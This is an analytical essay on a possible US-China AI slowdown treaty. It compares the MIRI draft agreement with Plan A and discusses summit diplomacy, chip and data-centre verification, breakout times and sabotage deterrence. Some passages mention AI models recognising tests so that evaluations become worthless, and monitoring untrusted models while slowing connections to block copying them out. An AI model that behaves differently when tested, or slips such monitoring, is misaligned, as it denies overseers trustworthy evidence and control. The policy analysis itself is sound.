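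Before Xi's return visit in September, Washington's list of topics included AI-directed cyberattacks, the sharing of threat information between laboratories, and Chinese distillation of American models, according to Tech Trenches. China wanted looser export controls. The two sides could conceivably have traded concessions on these issues, but neither list included a slowdown. Two days before the summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible.

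Campbell was right. In preparatory talks, the two governments had agreed to open an AI dialogue, and the United States had proposed that they notify each other of certain AI-related security incidents. At the summit of 24 September, according to The Brussels Times, the two presidents extended their trade truce by two months, set up a line for reporting AI emergencies and agreed to meet next in China before the extension ended. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not agree to slow it down, and Trump did not ask him to.

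The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* explains why an incident line was the easiest thing to agree on. Both governments would like AI that finds weaknesses in other people's systems, but neither wants a runaway agent or a misattributed attack to start a crisis between them. An incident line does not reduce either side's lead, so it requires little trust. The article ranks shared safety standards and testing methods as the next easiest. Common tests would not slow AI either, but they might give both governments the same evidence of danger and so help bring about the change of mind that Singer thinks possible.

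Under the promise to meet again, the next summit was due by late November. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips on 19 November, within that period. On 30 November Amodei restated his position that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote on the diplomacy, he praises the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, and cites only the September steps.

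## Writing a joint slowdown that each side can check

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise may hold anyway, since neither government wants a machine to start a war. A promise alone wouldn't be enough for a slowdown, because a government that secretly broke it might gain the lead.

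A slowdown is in one respect easier to check than rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because frontier models come from large data centres, which are few and hard to move. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways of verifying AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices.

### What to limit, for whom and for how long

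Negotiators can limit the compute in a single training run, the compute a country uses for AI research, or what the finished models can do. Training compute is the easiest to define, as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform during the run. But limiting it doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms or getting more out of a model by letting it work longer on each answer. A limit on research compute covers more, though someone has to decide which work counts as AI research. A limit on capabilities targets the danger itself, but developers can only measure a model's capabilities after training it, and the results may be worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested.

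A fixed compute limit also restricts capabilities less over time, because algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit would have to be 27 times lower after three years to hold capabilities where they were. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Governments that accepted this would be signing without knowing how low the limit might go.

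MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries could therefore start an agreement on their own, but it couldn't last long unless others joined.

How long a joint slowdown should last depends on what the negotiators fear most. People who think alignment will take decades want a treaty that can last that long, while those who expect treaties to break down want to finish the safety work before that happens. The two most complete designs differ mainly in length.

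### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper limit, so companies couldn't train new models on that scale, though they could keep using today's.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect the buildings that hold them. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small group that kept within the chip limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly. But if efficiency tripled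 every year, after four years the same 16 chips would do the work of about 1,300 today.

For that reason the draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Its writers call a research ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but they fear sudden advances as well as the steady trend. They note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. Companies could still develop AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use methods from an approved list.

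The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but each country would also run its own checks. The writers expect the ban to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. They concede that political support for it doesn't yet exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI work more visible.

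### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good choices, while other countries pursue their own interests, including by trying to cheat. The United States follows Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030, when the group thinks it would otherwise arrive in the story, to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), whose author wrote a small part of the plan, describes a proposal for the United States and China to take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would also find the existing chips and move almost all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would go on training and selling models, but only in these data centres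 and below a capability ceiling. Both countries would raise the ceiling together, and people everywhere could use the resulting models.

In the mid-2030s the two governments stop at models roughly as capable as the most brilliant people, then spend several years using them for alignment research and other problems. Because the models may not be aligned, people and other AI models monitor them, and the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Around 2040, once everyone is confident in the models, governments give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear launches but keep control of ordinary policy. Many people who like the rest of the plan will dislike that step, but the slowdown doesn't depend on it.

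Plan A moves faster than the MIRI draft because its writers expect agreements to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
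| Main limit | Training compute and research | A capability ceiling that rises over time |
| Chips | At most 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Nearly all in sites that both sides can audit |
| New research | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Published, with limits on the use of dangerous algorithms |
| Other countries | Join, under pressure if necessary | Join as observers and share the benefits |
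| Length | Potentially decades | Until about 2040 |

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A lacks decision procedures. The plan explains at length how governments would see each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to ban. The gap matters most for the ceiling, which a country would always want to raise sooner if it expected to benefit from the next step. MIRI's council provides a place for such decisions, but with two members it could easily deadlock.

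The groups' views are closer than the table suggests. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote that a longer halt like MIRI's might even be better than Plan A. Another contributor prefers restricting the chip supply while algorithms continue to improve slowly, and thinks that alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

### How each side could check

Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that there are no large undeclared ones. They can combine seven kinds of evidence, none of which is enough alone.

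Inspectors could count advanced chips by starting from the records of a few factories and following the chips to their buyers. This is possible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Governments could do much of this now, and the Institute for Progress wants the US Commerce Department to track sales of American chips. But the records will be wrong if buyers lie. For example, TSMC made millions of chip dies for Huawei through a proxy. A chip could also report its own location by answering a signed message, but anyone who extracted its secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

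*Satellite images and power data.* Researchers at Epoch AI already use satellite images and building permits to map American data centres, their owners and their power supply, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A big secret project at one site would be hard to miss because it would use so much power. If an H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 1.5 million of them need 2.1 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. But a government could split the chips among a hundred sites of 21 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary factories, or use newer chips that need less power for the same computing. A closed country may not publish building permits, and satellites can't show what the chips are doing.

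AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that data centre inspectors who work alongside staff, ask questions and examine the equipment by hand could already make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for a big run in a building the inspectors know, but smaller runs would be harder to detect, because a rack of chips that trains a model looks much like one that runs a model for customers.

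The traffic between racks is more informative, because racks constantly exchange large updates to the model's parameters during training, while a rack that answers customers mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could remove the fastest connections and limit the others. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 28 hours.

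MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which limits on communication between AI chips distinguished training from ordinary use. The firm Amodo has built a prototype of the equipment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, based on about a week's research, predicts that current prototypes will fail against reinforcement learning. Most of that work is running a model to attempt tasks, which needs little communication. A cheat could generate the attempts on the 95% of its compute under inspection and train on them with a hidden 5%. Both findings may be right, since reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pre-training. The weakness matters because post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, takes a growing share of companies' compute. A tight limit on incoming data would help, because the cheat has to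 send each improved model back into the inspected building.

A more ambitious method records all the data that enters or leaves an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every data cable that compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. The cluster's owner stores the data. An auditor can later demand any part of it, check it against the hash, and have a secure facility test whether it complies with the agreement without revealing the contents to the other side. A test might rerun the declared model to see whether it gives the same output. If auditors check one message in a thousand at random, a cheat who sends 1,000 false messages has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who sends 3,000 has a 95% chance.

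The recording devices can't detect signals hidden in radio waves or in the exact timing of messages, so the proposal adds a secure gateway to remove some of them. Engineers have built prototypes of the cable taps, but the complete system is still a design. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A should be ready in one to two years. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet. He adds that both governments would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

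They would also have to accept inspectors who might be spies. After the September summit Trump said, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he thought the United States was leading by a lot, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that circulated in the White House and found American data centres vulnerable to spying. If the report is right, inspectors would add less danger than officials fear, though few officials would draw that conclusion from it.

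*Audited disclosure of compute use.* Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job run on their chips, with the user, the chip type, the hours and whether the results feed into training. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs, and an independent auditor checks the published totals. The auditor can compare the log with the number of chips the company owns. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its log covers only 70 million, including idle time, the missing hours equal about 2,800 chips working all month. This comparison depends on an honest count of chips, and a company could still hide work by reporting busy chips as idle. In Larsen and Dean's example 7% of compute is idle, and the auditor would need power readings to confirm that. Companies could begin without a treaty, since most of the work is bookkeeping.

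*Evaluators inside companies.* METR's staff have already worked inside Anthropic. Evaluators like them can read research plans and ask why a job ran, which satellite images and logs don't show. But Anthropic chose whom to admit and redacted part of the evidence, and Beijing would probably not rely on an American non-profit. One reader of *AI 2040* proposes keeping Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replies that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. Mutual access could therefore help governments cheat, even though it makes cheating harder for companies.

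*Whistleblowers.* The MIRI draft relies on interviews with researchers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. The UN brief recommends legal protection for employees who report what their employers do. If each of 500 people on a secret project has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If AI does most of the research and the project needs only 50 people, the chance falls to 22%. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more than 500 people and remained largely hidden for years, so 92% may be too high for a state that punishes informers severely.

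Intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and satellites without the other side's permission. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute on their own, which would help the United States with or without a treaty. But an agency may be sure of a violation and unable to prove it without exposing its source, and the accused government will say the agency made it up.

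Monitoring could also come before any limit. War on the Rocks considers a bargain in which both countries continue development but let each other see enough to get early warning of danger. It calls this weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful. The bargain would also let them test logs and inspections before either side depended on them.

### How long a cheat needs

Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain a decisive advantage once it starts cheating. An agreement is safe only if the other side can detect and stop the cheating in less time.

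According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the chance of later detection.

The following example uses invented assumptions for everything else. The world has 200 million H100 equivalents when the deal starts. A decisive advantage takes *W* = 10 million chip-years, the work of 10 million H100s for a year. If methods don't improve, a cheat with *H* chips needs *W*/*H* years. If each year's methods are *a* times as efficient as the last, the time in years is

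*t* = ln(1 + (*W*/*H*) × ln *a*) ÷ ln *a*.

If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden project, and governments need six more months to agree on the evidence and stop it, the chance of stopping a breakout that takes *m* months in time is 1 − 0.9^(*m* − 6).

| Chips the cheat uses | Breakout if methods don't improve | Breakout if methods improve threefold a year | Chance of stopping it in time, with improving methods |
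|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 hidden (0.1%) | 600 months | 44 months | 98% |
| 1.5 million hidden (0.75%) | 80 months | 23 months | 83% |
| 2.8 million hidden (1.4%) | 43 months | 17 months | 69% |
| 20 million seized openly (10%) | 6 months | 5 months | None, if the response takes six months |

In this example, breakout time depends more on how fast methods improve than on the number of hidden chips. If methods keep improving, going from 200,000 chips to 1.5 million roughly halves the breakout time. For a project with 1.5 million chips, stopping that improvement more than triples it. The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade, but in this example it would take that long only if it had under a million chips and gained nothing from better methods. The group gives a similar reason for designing Plan A to let compute grow while holding back algorithms, which is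 that algorithms leak to secret projects and compute doesn't.

More compute also makes open cheating more dangerous. The MIRI draft acknowledges that its methods for detecting hidden cheating can't stop a government from expelling the inspectors and turning its monitored chips to research. If the world's stock of chips grew tenfold, the country in the last row of the table would hold 200 million and could do 10 million chip-years of work in about 18 days. Real research would take longer, because some experiments take weeks however many chips a country has, but there would still be very little time to respond.

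MIRI's researchers considered a plan to dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on strong inspections and a willingness to act against cheating.

All these figures depend on *W*, which nobody knows. If a decisive advantage took only 5 million chip-years, the cheat with 1.5 million chips would need 17 months instead of 23, and the chance of stopping it would drop from 83% to 69%. A government that thinks *W* is low should want fewer chips in existence as well as better inspections.

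Inspections may deter cheating without being certain to expose it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a principle from cryptography: a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is large enough. If cheating has an 83% chance of being caught, a government should cheat only if it values success at about five times the harm of exposure. Those odds would deter a government that wanted a better trade balance, but perhaps not one that expected permanent victory or believed the other side was cheating too.

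### Responding to a violation

The six months allowed for a response may not be enough. Kennedy ordered new American nuclear tests within four days in 1961, but he only had to instruct his own laboratories, while governments that discovered a secret AI project would have to make someone else stop.

The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and lets members escalate to disrupting the project. For countries outside the agreement, it relies first on controls on chips and chipmaking tools. In his talk on the proposed treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft, names destroying infrastructure as a possible penalty. He also acknowledges how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, which makes a severe penalty harder to justify.

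*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would disable the rival's project. It might begin by covertly interfering with training runs, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort attack the data centres physically. The threat requires no trust between the states, and the means to carry it out may already exist. The report that Perrigo describes also warned that cheap sabotage could put an American data centre out of action for months.

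The hardest question is when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Such a project becomes more dangerous gradually, with no unmistakable signal like a missile launch, and a data centre serving customers can switch to research within hours. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion it may attack a country that has kept its word. If that country has nuclear weapons, the sabotage could cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. A rival may also conclude that nobody would take that risk to stop a training run, and go ahead with it.

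The threat of attack could also make verification harder, because governments that expect to be attacked have good reason to bury their data centres, scatter their chips and conceal their power supply. A peaceful site would then look like a secret one. Destroying chips also doesn't destroy a finished model, since its owner can keep copies elsewhere and run them on the remaining chips.

An agreed limit would remove some of the uncertainty. If both governments have promised not to train above 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run a hundred times larger is a clear violation, and each knows in advance what the other will object to. Plan A would also put each side's newest computers on territory the other can reach, so a government that broke the deal would risk its own advantage. Leaders would have to accept foreign power over some of their most valuable equipment, which would be hard to defend at home.

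Smaller penalties may be more credible because governments would actually use them. The supervisors of a chip factory could stop deliveries to a country on the day it turned inspectors away. If the treaty specified that penalty, it would take effect without a new negotiation. Stopping deliveries wouldn't stop a country that already had enough chips, so the threat is most useful early in an agreement or when chip stocks are small.

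### Ending the slowdown

The MIRI draft suggests conditions for lifting the ban but leaves the details open. Before then, alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over several years, and experts should agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious, internationally monitored project should be ready to take over development. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

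A longer list of conditions makes it easier to argue that one of them is missing. A country that expected to be behind when the ban ended would have a reason to find fault with the evidence. The paper also foresees leaders weighing the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A suspicion that nobody could confirm might then end the ban, whether or not alignment was solved.

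Plan A replaces a single decision with many small ones as the ceiling on AI capability rises. If a new level of capability caused trouble, both governments could hold the ceiling there. The final step is harder because much of the evidence that AI is aligned would come from AI models doing alignment research, a circularity Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. In the plan, people get useful work out of models they don't fully trust, check it, and use it to build models they can trust more. Whether that works depends on how well people can judge research they couldn't have done themselves.

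Either treaty could also require a country to give notice before it leaves, with inspectors staying until the notice period ends. Six months' notice would double the time available in the example where a country seizes 20 million chips. But the requirement would restrain only a government that followed the rules when leaving.

### If the agreement collapses

Suppose an agreement fails after five years in which methods became three times as efficient each year. A given amount of compute would then achieve 243 times as much as at the start. A training run at the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the 16 chips that anyone could keep at home would do the work of about 3,900. Forethought warns that banned algorithms could accumulate in public and speed up the race that followed. Cheaper training would also let more companies and countries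 take part.

Plan A calls for publishing research, which would give a cheat more to copy, but its designers accept that risk for the sake of public oversight. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lists full transparency about research among the plan's principles. One critic would restrict what researchers may tell each other, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons. A member of the project replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Under secrecy, outsiders would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they had found.

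If it worked, MIRI's proposed research ban would leave less knowledge to exploit after a collapse of the agreement. Inspectors could enforce it fairly well against large experiments, but they would struggle to stop someone from working out an idea on paper and testing it on a few legal chips.

By the time an agreement collapsed, the shared ceiling and open research could also have let China draw level with the United States in models, though not in chips. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller gap between the top two teams leaves each with less room for safety. The race that followed could therefore be more reckless than the one before the agreement, unless alignment research had advanced enough in the meantime to offset the smaller gap. This is why Plan A's supporters want to slow capabilities only while safety research is catching up.

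The two governments might not get a second chance to negotiate. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university has enough computing power to train a dangerous model, neither side can verify a deal, because anyone could hide the few machines needed.
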